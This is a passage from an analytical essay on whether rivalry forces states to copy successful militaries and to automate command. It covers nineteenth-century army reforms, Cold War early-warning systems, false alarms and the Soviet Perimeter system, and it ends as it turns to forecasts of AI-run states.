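Further defeats, above all in the war with Russia of 1768–74, cast doubt on the Ottoman Empire's survival. Selim III, who came to the throne in 1789, began a serious military reform, and in 1826 a later sultan, Mahmud II, abolished the janissaries, the old infantry corps that had obstructed it. Central revenue rose more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War. Karaman and Pamuk suggest that this helped the empire survive until then, though Britain and France also helped by fighting Russia on its side in the 1850s. The pressure of war did lead the empire to strengthen itself, but this took well over a century of lost wars.

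Japan responded much faster than China, though it had lost less. In the 1850s Western powers imposed treaties that limited Japan's tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. The government that took power in 1868 started with very low central taxes and raised them to more than ten days' wages per head before the First World War. China had to accept similar treaties and also lost wars and territory, but its central taxes stayed low throughout the nineteenth century.

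A penalty short of disappearance leaves a government some choice about whether to reform, and the choice depends on who would lose from reform. When a province is lost, the treasury loses its revenue and the inhabitants lose their government, but the men in the capital who profit from the old system may hardly notice. The Polish magnates who went to Saint Petersburg in 1792 preferred Russian domination to a constitution that reduced their power at home.

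## How closely do states copy the most successful army?

States die too rarely for selection alone to spread a practice quickly, so the compulsion argument depends mostly on emulation. The Prussian army is a good test of Waltz's prediction that states will copy a successful rival, because every government could see its victories and most had decades to respond before 1914. It defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and in 1870–71 it led the other German armies to victory over France, whose army many foreign officers had admired.

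Under the Prussian system, young men served for about three years and then passed into the reserve, so a fairly small peacetime army could grow several times larger in war. Each army corps drew its men from its own district, which sped up mobilization. The general staff, whose officers had trained at a demanding war academy, prepared war plans and railway timetables in peacetime and advised commanders in the field. In the summer of 1870 the railways carried more than 400,000 men to the French frontier in under three weeks.

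### The spread of the Prussian model

Austria-Hungary introduced general conscription in 1868, two years after Prussia defeated Austria, and Russia did so in 1874. Other countries adopted the parts of the Prussian system at very different times.

| Country | General conscription | General staff | Departure from the Prussian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1872 | 1870s | Many educated men served shorter terms until 1905 |
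| Japan | 1873 | 1878 | French officers trained the army first |
| Britain | 1916 | 1904–06 | The peacetime army consisted of volunteers |
| United States | 1917 | 1903 | Conscription ended with the war and returned only in 1940 |

France had the strongest reason to copy Prussia, but it was slow to copy the Prussian command system. The Prussian chief of staff planned a war and then, in effect, directed it. Until 1911, France had one general who prepared the plans and another who expected to command. Republican politicians were reluctant to give one soldier so much power.

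Japan did not simply copy the most successful army. It kept French instructors until 1880, a decade after Prussia defeated France, and the German officer Jakob Meckel began teaching at its staff college only in 1885. Its new conscripts fought their first major campaign in 1877 against rebellious samurai, the old warrior class, so the government had a domestic use for a mass army before it used one against a foreign power.

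Britain and the United States could wait to create general staffs because the sea protected them, but this doesn't explain why they eventually acted. Both did so after wars they had won but managed badly, Britain against the Boers in South Africa and the United States against Spain. A general staff costs little compared with a fleet, so money can't explain a delay of more than thirty years.

### Threat in South America

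In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), the political scientist João Resende-Santos extends Waltz's theory by asking why Argentina, Brazil and Chile imported European military systems. All three had recently been on the winning side in a war. According to a review by Andrew Kirkendall, quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Resende-Santos argues that the winners learned from these victories how poor their armies were, and that they became less safe because their neighbours resented their territorial gains.

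Chile was the first state in the region to copy the Prussian army. It had taken land from Bolivia and Peru in the War of the Pacific (1879–83) and feared that Argentina would attack. In 1885 it hired a German captain, Emil Körner, who rebuilt its officer training on Prussian lines. Chile introduced conscription in 1900 and bought 100,000 Mauser rifles and a large amount of Krupp artillery. Resende-Santos's *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* describes this as importing the Prussian army "wholesale" and says it set a standard for the whole region.

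Argentina relied on its old army for another decade. Resende-Santos, in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, rules out lack of money as the reason, since Argentina's economy grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1870 and 1914. By 1896 the war minister was warning that the country could no longer "improvise armies". A German mission arrived in 1899, when war with Chile seemed close, and conscription followed in 1901. The timing supports the argument that threat drives states to copy, although Argentina was slow to respond, since its main rival had been rearming for ten years.

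Brazil was the slowest. Its first two presidents after the monarchy fell in 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. But civilians distrusted the military, and the state governments were strong enough to block compulsory service, according to the review as reported by Far Outliers. Brazil passed a conscription law in 1908 but didn't begin enforcing it until 1916. When it hired a large foreign mission after the First World War, it chose the French, who had just beaten Germany.

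Threat therefore explains much about which states reformed their armies first, but governments also needed money and the power to overrule opponents. The value of South American exports rose almost tenfold between the early 1870s and the late 1920s, which paid for the rifles and the foreign instructors. A modern army was also useful at home. Major revolts led by people outside the government fell from about 22 a decade in the region between 1830 and 1899 to about nine a decade between 1900 and 1929. This domestic use makes it harder to attribute the reforms to foreign rivals alone, even if fear of them came first.

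The copies were also incomplete. Chile adopted German drill and uniforms, but its officers did not stay out of politics, and Körner himself joined the rebels in the 1891 civil war. Kirkendall notes that civilian governments introduced the reforms, which weakened civilian authority over the armed forces in the long run. Peru, which had lost the War of the Pacific, hired French officers in the 1890s while Chile employed Germans. The choice mattered less than it might seem, because by then France had already borrowed so much from Prussia.

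### Defeat and divided elites

Prussia had itself adopted much of its military system from Napoleon's France after a disastrous defeat in 1806. In *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, the political scientist Deborah Avant examines how France, Prussia and Britain came to rely on their own citizens, whether conscripts or volunteers, instead of hired foreigners. She argues that reform became likely when a military failure had discredited the old army and the ruling coalition was divided over reform or indifferent to it.

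| Case | Military failure | Ruling coalition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France after the Seven Years War | Defeat | Divided | Reform |
| Prussia before 1806 | None | Divided | Plans only |
| Prussia after 1806 | Defeat | Divided | Reform |
| Britain after the American Revolution | Defeat | United | Little reform |
| Britain after 1815 | None | United | No reform |
| Britain in the 1870s | Poor performance in the Crimea and India | Divided | Reform |

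Britain's ruling class opposed army reform because the existing army suited it. Officers bought their commissions, so most were men of property, and Parliament trusted such men not to help the crown against it. Before Edward Cardwell, the war minister, could end the purchase of commissions in 1871, he had to persuade Parliament that the crown would lose its remaining control over the army. He also had to save money. He copied the short terms of service that built up Prussia's reserves, but not conscription.

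Avant's study examines what Prussia learned from its defeat by France in 1806. Prussian reformers said that France had won because its soldiers were citizens who believed in their cause. But at Auerstedt, one of the two decisive battles, about 50,000 Prussians lost to about 26,000 French. The Prussian commander was incompetent, princes insisted on separate commands, and the king refused to use spies. Conservative officers reasonably concluded that Prussia needed better generals and a more professional army. The reformers prevailed because they already had a plan, dominated the commission that investigated the defeat, and had allies who wanted political reform.

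Prussia's later victories made the citizen army the obvious model for other states. Avant argues that a small professional army, open to foreigners, might have done as well. Britain fought Napoleon successfully in Spain and Portugal with many foreign troops. Such an army was probably a more realistic alternative in 1806 than in 1870, when railways could supply far larger armies. But the compulsion argument still has a gap, because a government that wants to copy a winner has to decide which of its practices produced the victory, and politicians at home influence that decision.

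Avant's evidence comes from only six cases in three countries, and she had to interpret them loosely. Britain's failure in the Crimean War was embarrassing, but it was on the winning side. Chile and Argentina reformed after victories. Defeat seems to have mattered most for the countries that created the model. Later governments could point to Prussia's success, and fear of a neighbour could push them to reform even if they hadn't lost a war. Brazil's experience still supports her other condition, since the men who would have lost power to a national army stopped it.

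### The Ottoman army before 1826

After many defeats, the Ottoman sultan Selim III created a separate "New Order" infantry with European drill in the 1790s, and by 1806 it had more than 20,000 men. The janissaries, who had allies among the religious scholars, saw it as a threat. Many men on their payroll were shopkeepers and craftsmen who rarely fought. In 1807 mutinous troops and janissaries forced Selim to disband the new force and then deposed him. A grand vizier who revived the plan the next year died in a janissary attack.

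Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, waited eighteen years before moving against the janissaries. He promoted loyal officers, strengthened the artillery and won over leading scholars. The janissaries lost prestige by failing to suppress the Greek revolt that began in 1821, while the Egyptian governor's army, trained by European officers, did much better. When the janissaries rebelled in June 1826, Mahmud's gunners shelled their barracks. Thousands died, and he abolished the corps.

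Avant's argument fits the Ottoman case well, although she does not discuss it. Repeated defeats gave the sultans a motive for reform, but reform succeeded only after Mahmud had separated the janissaries from their allies. Both the delay and the reform itself weakened the empire. It had destroyed its old infantry before the new one was ready, and Russia defeated it in 1828–29. In 1839 it lost to Egypt at Nezib, where the Ottoman commander ignored the advice of a young Prussian officer, Helmuth von Moltke, who later led the Prussian general staff in the victories of 1866 and 1870.

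### Cost, disruption and the alternatives to copying

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general explanation, which he calls adoption-capacity theory, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). In this theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much it disrupts the organization that adopts it. An innovation costs more if each unit is expensive and if the technology has no civilian buyers to share the expense. It is more disruptive if it changes what a force sees as its main job or lowers the standing of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

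The aircraft carrier shows the difference between owning a weapon and adopting a new way of fighting. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at battleship warfare, and at first it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies learned to use the carrier as a floating airfield whose aircraft could strike far beyond the range of any gun. In those navies, it replaced the battleship, which had been at the centre of an officer's career.

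Aircraft carriers are extremely expensive, and few navies have ever operated large ones. Argentina bought a second-hand British carrier and had it at sea when the Falklands War began in 1982. After a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, the carrier returned to port. The threat from British submarines kept it out of the rest of the war, although none had attacked it.

The theory helps explain the uneven spread of the Prussian model. A general staff needs few people and little equipment, but it takes authority away from ministers and senior generals. Rich countries could therefore be slow to create one, while Chile, with a small army and a recent scare, could move quickly. Broad technologies can take even longer to change armies, as electricity did. The theory's weakness is that disruption is hard to measure in advance, so analysts may call a reform disruptive only because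 they know an army resisted it.

Copying is only one way to answer a stronger rival. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union built submarines, bombers and missiles to sink American carriers instead of trying to match the carrier fleet. France copied Prussian conscription, but it also allied with Russia because it had fewer people than Germany (about 40 million to 65 million in 1914). Brazil, which had lagged behind Argentina for decades, allied with the United States in the Second World War. Far Outliers reports Kirkendall's judgment that this alliance helped transform the balance of power in South America.

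A state may also try a substitute before copying. According to Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, Russia's attempts at military reform in 1992, 1997 and 2003 did not transform its forces, and in 2008 it began its largest reform since the creation of the Red Army in 1918. Before 2008 it relied heavily on nuclear weapons to offset its weak conventional army. The 2008 reform followed a short war with Georgia that Russia had won clumsily, and it replaced most of the army's large divisions with smaller brigades, closer to Western practice. Russia later turned many of the brigades back into divisions.

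### Do countries adopt technology faster in a competitive world?

Case studies can't show how often rivalry speeds up copying. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tried to measure this for twenty technologies in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. In their theory, firms and workers who would lose from a new technology ask the government to block it. A government is more willing to refuse them when it expects disputes with other states. In their model, disputes escalate only between fairly equal opponents, because a much weaker state backs down. Governments therefore have more to fear from falling behind when power is spread more evenly.

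They measured power by each state's average share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. They combined these shares into an index of concentration:

K = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here *s* is a state's share of power and *n* is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has all the power. If one of ten states has 37 per cent of the power and the others have 7 per cent each, the index is 0.3. If the largest state's share then falls to 28 per cent and the others rise to 8 per cent each, the index falls to 0.2.

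Milner and Solstad calculated how fast each technology's use per person grew in each country every year. At an average level of concentration, use grew by about 4.3 per cent a year. When the concentration index fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected rate rose to 5.6 per cent. Over ten years, use would grow by about 72 per cent at the higher rate, compared with 52 per cent at the lower one. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

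In Sweden, for example, parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament met the following month. Nobody had attacked Sweden, but the future finance minister Johan August Gripenstedt compared railways to fortifications, and the state soon began to build the main lines. By the early 1870s it was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on them.

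The statistical result is weaker than the number of observations suggests. The main analysis has more than 82,000, but the index has only one value for the whole world each year, so the analysis effectively compares fewer than 190 years. Anything else that changed worldwide over the same period could distort the result. When Milner and Solstad compared years directly and allowed for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect shrank by about a third. They also tried other measures in their *Online Appendix*. The number of coalitions that could command at least half of the great powers' resources had no detectable effect once they allowed for democracy, but the share of power held by the top four states still had one.

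Most of the twenty technologies were civilian, including tractors, telephones and televisions. The effect grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad dropped televisions and cash machines, which would hardly help a country in a conflict. Countries also adopted technology slightly faster when military spending rose among their neighbours and the great powers. Both findings support their explanation. Their study is therefore moderate evidence that an insecure world speeds up the spread of machines, but it provides little evidence about how governments organize themselves, because it left out management practices and education.

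### Weapons, organization and government

Weapons spread most easily, because a minister can order them from abroad with borrowed money and few people at home lose anything as a result. Brazil, for example, bought several hundred thousand Mauser rifles in the early 1900s, before it could enforce conscription.

Armies copied organization more slowly and left out whatever threatened powerful people. The delay was a few years for Austria-Hungary and France, which Prussia had beaten, and several decades for Britain, the United States and Brazil. The compulsion argument fits states that faced a strong neighbour fairly well, but it is poor at predicting exactly what they would copy or when, because opponents at home could delay a reform for a generation.

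Governments do not seem to have needed to copy Prussia's political system to get the benefits of its army. The Prussian reformers of 1806 had wanted some form of national representation to go with military service, but the king accepted only the military service. France was a republic when it built its new army. Japan did borrow from Prussia's constitution in 1889, but its leaders had their own reason to like a system that left the emperor's ministers largely independent of parliament. Argentina, by contrast, introduced the secret ballot and compulsory voting for men in 1912, while German-trained officers were running its army, and used the army's conscription lists as the electoral roll.

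## Did the Cold War force the superpowers to automate command?

From the 1950s until 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each faced a rival that could destroy its cities within hours, and later within half an hour. If rivalry ever forces governments to automate command, by having machines detect threats, recommend responses or carry them out, it should have done so during this period.

### Bombers and the SAGE computers

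In September 1949 an American weather plane collected air samples east of the Kamchatka peninsula. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they were so radioactive that only an atomic explosion could account for them. The Soviet Union now had the bomb, but American air defence still depended on people who watched radar screens, telephoned in reports and plotted them on a board, which was too slow for a large raid. The Air Force therefore paid for a computer network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to develop in 1951.

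Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to regional direction centres, where a computer combined them into tracks and showed them on consoles. An operator could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to request information about it or, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, to give it an identification number. Officers decided whether an aircraft was hostile and what to send against it. The computer then calculated where the fighter should intercept the bomber, could steer the fighter there through its autopilot, and guided it home.

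By 1963 the SAGE network had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three combat centres, and MITRE's *The SAGE Story* puts its cost above that of the Manhattan Project. But the main threat now came from missiles, which SAGE could not stop. Les Earnest, one of its engineers, later called it "a great peacetime defense system", according to *History of Computing #1* in Dr. Dobb's.

The historian Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that the threat alone does not explain SAGE. In his account, Americans pictured the Cold War as a struggle inside a closed system that they could watch and control with advanced technology, and the computer suited that picture. In a passage on the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, he calls SAGE "a dream, a myth, a metaphor for total defense" and writes that the initiative came from scientists and engineers.

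The Air Force's doubts about SAGE support Edwards's account. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee 2015) finds that many officers distrusted the system. The service had a competing design, ADIS, which was less advanced but built around its needs and traditions. The Soviet bomb explains why the government paid for air defence, but not why it chose the more automated design. In the late 1950s the Air Force began nearly two dozen computerized command systems, and *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar 2019) traces most of them to SAGE. Edwards's account is weaker on the Soviet Union, whose armed forces also built computer networks for air and missile defence despite a very different political culture.

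### Minutes to decide

A bomber takes hours to reach its target and can turn back, but a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour and nobody can recall it. The first American radars for detecting missiles, in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' warning. Satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes in the early 1970s, although a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

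Missiles in fixed silos were easy to find, and American planners feared that accurate Soviet warheads would destroy them on the ground. Launch on warning would avoid this by firing the missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 estimate that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If satellites gave 28 minutes' warning and officers needed ten to check it and reach the president, he would have 11 minutes to decide. With 15 minutes' warning, he would have no time.

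Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly told a general in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to ensure that enough survived. In 1968 planners at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, considered launch on warning the "best military answer" to one kind of submarine attack, but "politically unacceptable". In 1970 the arms negotiator Paul Nitze said it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he conceded that Soviet missiles might force Washington into it.

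By the late 1970s the war plan included the option to launch on warning. William Odom, a White House military aide, objected that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. In October 1979 he had taken a call about a missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, the false alarm made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The government kept the option anyway. Under a 1981 directive, the United States was not to rely on launching on warning, but was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would.

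False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. If sensors never miss an attack, the share of alarms that are real is

real share = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

Here *a* is the expected number of attacks in a period and *f* is the expected number of false alarms. In 1969 a White House analyst thought the new satellites might produce one false alarm a year. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack in a calm year is one in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand is then real, and an officer can safely suspect the equipment. But suppose the chance of attack in one week of acute crisis is one in a hundred. The expected number of false alarms that week is 1/52, so about one alarm in three is real, and dismissing it is very dangerous even though the screen looks the same as in a calm year.

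A second, independent type of sensor helps a great deal because the two are unlikely to fail together, but not if the error arises in the computers that combine their reports.

### How people caught the false alarms

Computers caused the two best-known American false alarms. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assessed warnings. Screens showed some 1,400 missiles, and the system automatically passed the warning to other command centres, as designed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that ten fighters took off, and that the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers called off the alert after checking with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no attack.

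The physicist Pavel Podvig reconstructs the second case, a 33-minute alert on 3 June 1980, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At about 2:25 that morning, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews were on their way to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. But false numbers kept appearing at other centres, and at 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference. The Pacific forces' flying command post then took off.

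The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD's computer tested the line by constantly sending a message that reported 000 missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Three days later, while NORAD was running the same computer to find the fault, the error came back and the crews started their engines again.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. during one of these alarms warning that 2,200 missiles were on the way. He was about to call the president when he heard that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

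Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Podvig is less reassured, because the officers kept working through checklists triggered by the numbers on the screen even though they could see data from some of the sensors, which showed no attack. He suspects that officers would find it even harder to dismiss an assessment by a sophisticated AI system if nobody at NORAD could explain how the system had reached it. Still, everything the officers ordered in June 1980 was reversible.

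Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, stress how tense relations were that autumn, with American missiles about to arrive in Europe. Satellites reported five American missiles, probably because sunlight had reflected off clouds. Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

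The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says that he did not report the missiles to his superiors. In other accounts, the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, and Petrov telephoned to say that it was wrong. It is also unclear whether he prevented a war, as people often say he did. Several command centres ranked above his, and Soviet plans at the time relied mainly on striking back after enemy warheads had exploded. But nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

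A machine that read sensor data directly and required two kinds of sensor to agree could probably have rejected all three alarms. Petrov's idea of how a nuclear war would begin is harder to turn into a rule.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders came to fear a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, said in an interview with Daily Kos (2009) that a directive Carter signed in 1980 made the Soviet leadership a target, and that American officials leaked this on purpose. The United States also began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, and the Kremlin thought they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

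The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, was the first to describe it publicly. His account and Hoffman's suggest that it worked as follows.

1. In a crisis, the leadership or general staff switched the system on and sent it part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Instruments looked for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether the lines to the high command were dead.
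3. If the system was on, the lines were dead and bombs had exploded, three or four duty officers in a buried concrete sphere could order retaliation.
4. Command rockets then took off and radioed launch orders to nuclear missiles across the country, which fired without any action by their own crews.

American intelligence watched a Soviet test on 13 November 1984 without understanding it. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) explains that a rocket fired from Kapustin Yar relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched itself towards Kamchatka about 40 minutes after the rocket was fired.

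Soviet planners also drew up a version without the duty officers, the true "Dead Hand". According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Hoffman's book, commanders worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience. This motive for automation has more to do with a government's control of its own soldiers than with speed. Hoffman says the planners rejected this version because even they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers.

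Accounts differ on how much the Dead Hand crew could decide. Hoffman calls them a "human firewall", while Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that machines did the rest. RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that can launch without commands from the leadership. Even on Hoffman's account, officers cut off from Moscow with a checklist of three conditions would have had much less room for judgement than Petrov.

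Perimeter's purpose is uncertain too. The journalist Nicholas Thompson told NPR (KPBS, 2009) that the designers meant to restrain their own leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is real. This would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, since a secret system cannot deter an enemy. But Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Valery Yarynich, an officer who had helped to perfect the system, told him the secrecy was "utter stupidity", which suggests that Yarynich saw Perimeter as a deterrent. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on constant alert, whereas Thompson said in 2009 that it still existed but was not on high alert. Almost all of this rests on interviews, because Russia has not released the documents.

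The United States also feared losing its leaders, and dealt with this mainly by giving authority to people. In 1959–60, Eisenhower issued instructions that allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Blair says that such arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s and applied under conditions much like those that triggered Perimeter, namely lost communications and nuclear explosions on home soil. Rivalry may have forced both governments to find a way to retaliate without their leaders, but it did not force them to use a machine. The Soviet Union probably chose one partly because the Communist Party was reluctant to let generals decide.

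### Other ways to gain time

When Nitze worried about the Minuteman silos in 1970, he saw three choices: building a force able to strike first, launching on warning, or moving the missiles to sea. Submarines were very hard to find, so a country that relied on them had no need to fire within minutes. Waltz expected this security from a force able to survive a first strike. Stronger silos also helped, and McNamara thought they made early warning less important.

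The people who had to give the launch order were vulnerable to attack. Blair (2014) argues that during the Cold War neither side could risk waiting out an attack, because its command and communications were too fragile. The US Strategic Air Command therefore kept a command plane in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990, with a general aboard who could take over if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed. Both countries also dug deep command bunkers.

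In the 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, devices that prevent a weapon from working without a code. These locks make theft or unauthorized use less likely, but if only the leaders hold the codes, killing the leaders can make the whole arsenal unusable. For this reason, Perimeter sent out unlock codes with its launch order. According to Blair, the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes they needed for a full attack, whatever the public believed.

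Arms control could remove a threat. A 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershing IIs, which had first arrived in West Germany four years earlier, and all other American and Soviet land-based missiles of similar range. The two governments had also agreed in 1976 on a way to exchange urgent messages about nuclear incidents.

Yet launch on warning outlasted the Cold War. As a candidate, George W. Bush criticized the high alert of American missiles, and Barack Obama called for launch under attack to play a smaller role. Neither changed the posture as president, and the National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. A plan for the United States and Russia to share early-warning data in a joint centre also failed after a decade of bickering. Governments can thus adopt a practice because of a rival and keep it for domestic reasons.

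### OGAS

The Soviet Union also had a plan to computerize its economic administration. Planners set targets for tens of thousands of enterprises, largely on paper. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, proposed to Nikita Khrushchev that military computers should also serve the civilian economy. The army rejected the idea, and Kitov lost his post and his Party membership. Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962. His plan, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS, would have connected a computer centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices.

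Rivalry with the United States should have helped Glushkov. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that an all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give Moscow a tremendous advantage. In 1969 the American military connected the first computers of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and Soviet leaders took a new interest in Glushkov's plan.

Benjamin Peters's history *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) attributes the plan's failure mainly to competition among Soviet institutions. The Central Statistical Administration and the Ministry of Finance each wanted control of the network and its funding. When the Politburo discussed OGAS on 1 October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for simpler uses of computers, such as those he had seen at a poultry farm, where computers switched lights and music on and off to make the hens lay more eggs.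 Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who might have overruled him, were absent. The Politburo approved separate systems for ministries and enterprises instead of a national network, and many of these systems could not exchange data. Factory managers did not want a network either, because they hid reserves from the planners and bartered informally for supplies.

The ministries, like the Ottoman janissaries, could obstruct a reform that threatened them even though the state had a dangerous rival. The Soviet armed forces, however, got their computer networks in the same years. They had a single chain of command and a narrow task for the machines, and did not have to win over competing ministries.

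OGAS is an imperfect test of the compulsion argument, however. The United States left most economic decisions to firms, so it had no such system for the Soviet Union to copy. The network would also have been extremely expensive, and managers who falsified paper reports could have entered false figures into it too. It might not have made the Soviet Union much stronger even if the ministries had let it go ahead.

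### What the superpowers automated

Each government drew the line between machines and people in roughly the same place.

| Task | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting missiles and passing on warnings | Mostly machines | Mostly machines |
| Judging whether a warning was true | People, following checklists | People at several levels |
| Deciding to fire | President, or commanders with delegated authority | Leaders, or Perimeter's duty officers |
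| Sending the order to the missiles | Machines and launch crews | Crews, or machines alone under Perimeter |

Rivalry explains the first row well. Nobody could track hundreds of aircraft or missiles by telephone, and both countries automated the tracking despite their different politics. Edwards's ideas about control help explain the form automation took in the United States.

Rivalry also created pressure to automate the decision to fire, as the interest in launch on warning and the Dead Hand plan shows. Both governments resisted it because they knew from experience that the machines made mistakes, and a mistaken launch would have been as disastrous as a surprise attack. A government that adopts most military innovations too early wastes money, but one that automated launch too early might have destroyed itself. Submarines, flying command posts and delegated authority gave both governments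 other ways to guarantee retaliation.

Neither superpower suffered for keeping people in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but no nuclear attack ever tested whether those people could have acted in time.

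## What do forecasts of automated states take from this literature?

The superpowers automated missile detection and parts of their launch systems. Some forecasters expect rivalry to leave governments little choice but to hand AI far more, including the work of officials, soldiers and judges. One of these forecasts cites Tilly. Others start from the history of technology, evolutionary biology or nuclear strategy and reach an argument similar to Waltz's.

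### Competition and the path of technology

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, stated the argument in very general terms in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He was joining a dispute over who controls technological change. Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and other writers had described technology as a force with its own direction. Social constructivists later studied how particular inventions developed and found that people had argued over rival designs, with no outcome settled in advance. They used "technological determinism" mainly as a term of criticism.

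Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. A historian who looks closely at a few years sees individuals making choices. Over centuries and whole societies, those choices matter less because competition removes many of their results. Dafoe calls this mechanism "military-economic adaptationism", and he restated it in a February 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology at first. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage, pressure from that group eventually reaches the rest, and they either adopt the technology or lose their resources to that group.

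This is very close to Waltz's claim that states emulate their successful rivals or fail, but Dafoe applies it to whole "ways of living" and adds other layers of selection. A society that can beat its neighbours may still ruin its environment. He also allows for "vicarious selection", in which a government imagines a defeat and reforms before it suffers one, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. This explains how competition could shape policy in years without war. It also makes the theory hard to test, as Dafoe recognizes, because a reform prompted by imagined danger can look just like one prompted by an ideology of military greatness.

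Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government brought gunmakers together and, in Dafoe's account, paid them not to make guns, though Japan never gave up firearms entirely. Japan kept this policy for about two centuries. In 1853, Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and said he would come back with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe likes the case because the outside pressure is easy to see, but he admits that few other cases are as clear. China faced similar pressure but did not reform its taxes. The Japanese case therefore shows that competition can force a society to change, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

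A second example is weaker. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, Dafoe says that Britain kept its small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until the Second World War made them too costly. But in 1926, in peacetime, Parliament created the board that built the national grid. The prospect of cheaper electricity may have been enough to bring about the change without the pressure of war.

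In the interview, Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks fear of losing ground to an adversary can still drive domestic reforms. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, an article in *International Security*, instead calls great-power competition "endemic" to the modern system of industrialized states. The two views are compatible if great powers keep competing while conquest becomes rare.

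The long timescale is a bigger problem for using Dafoe's theory to forecast AI. A pattern that holds over centuries is weak evidence of what a government must do in the next ten or twenty years. Tokugawa Japan diverged from other powers for generations before a stronger one forced it to open its ports.

### Selection among the machines

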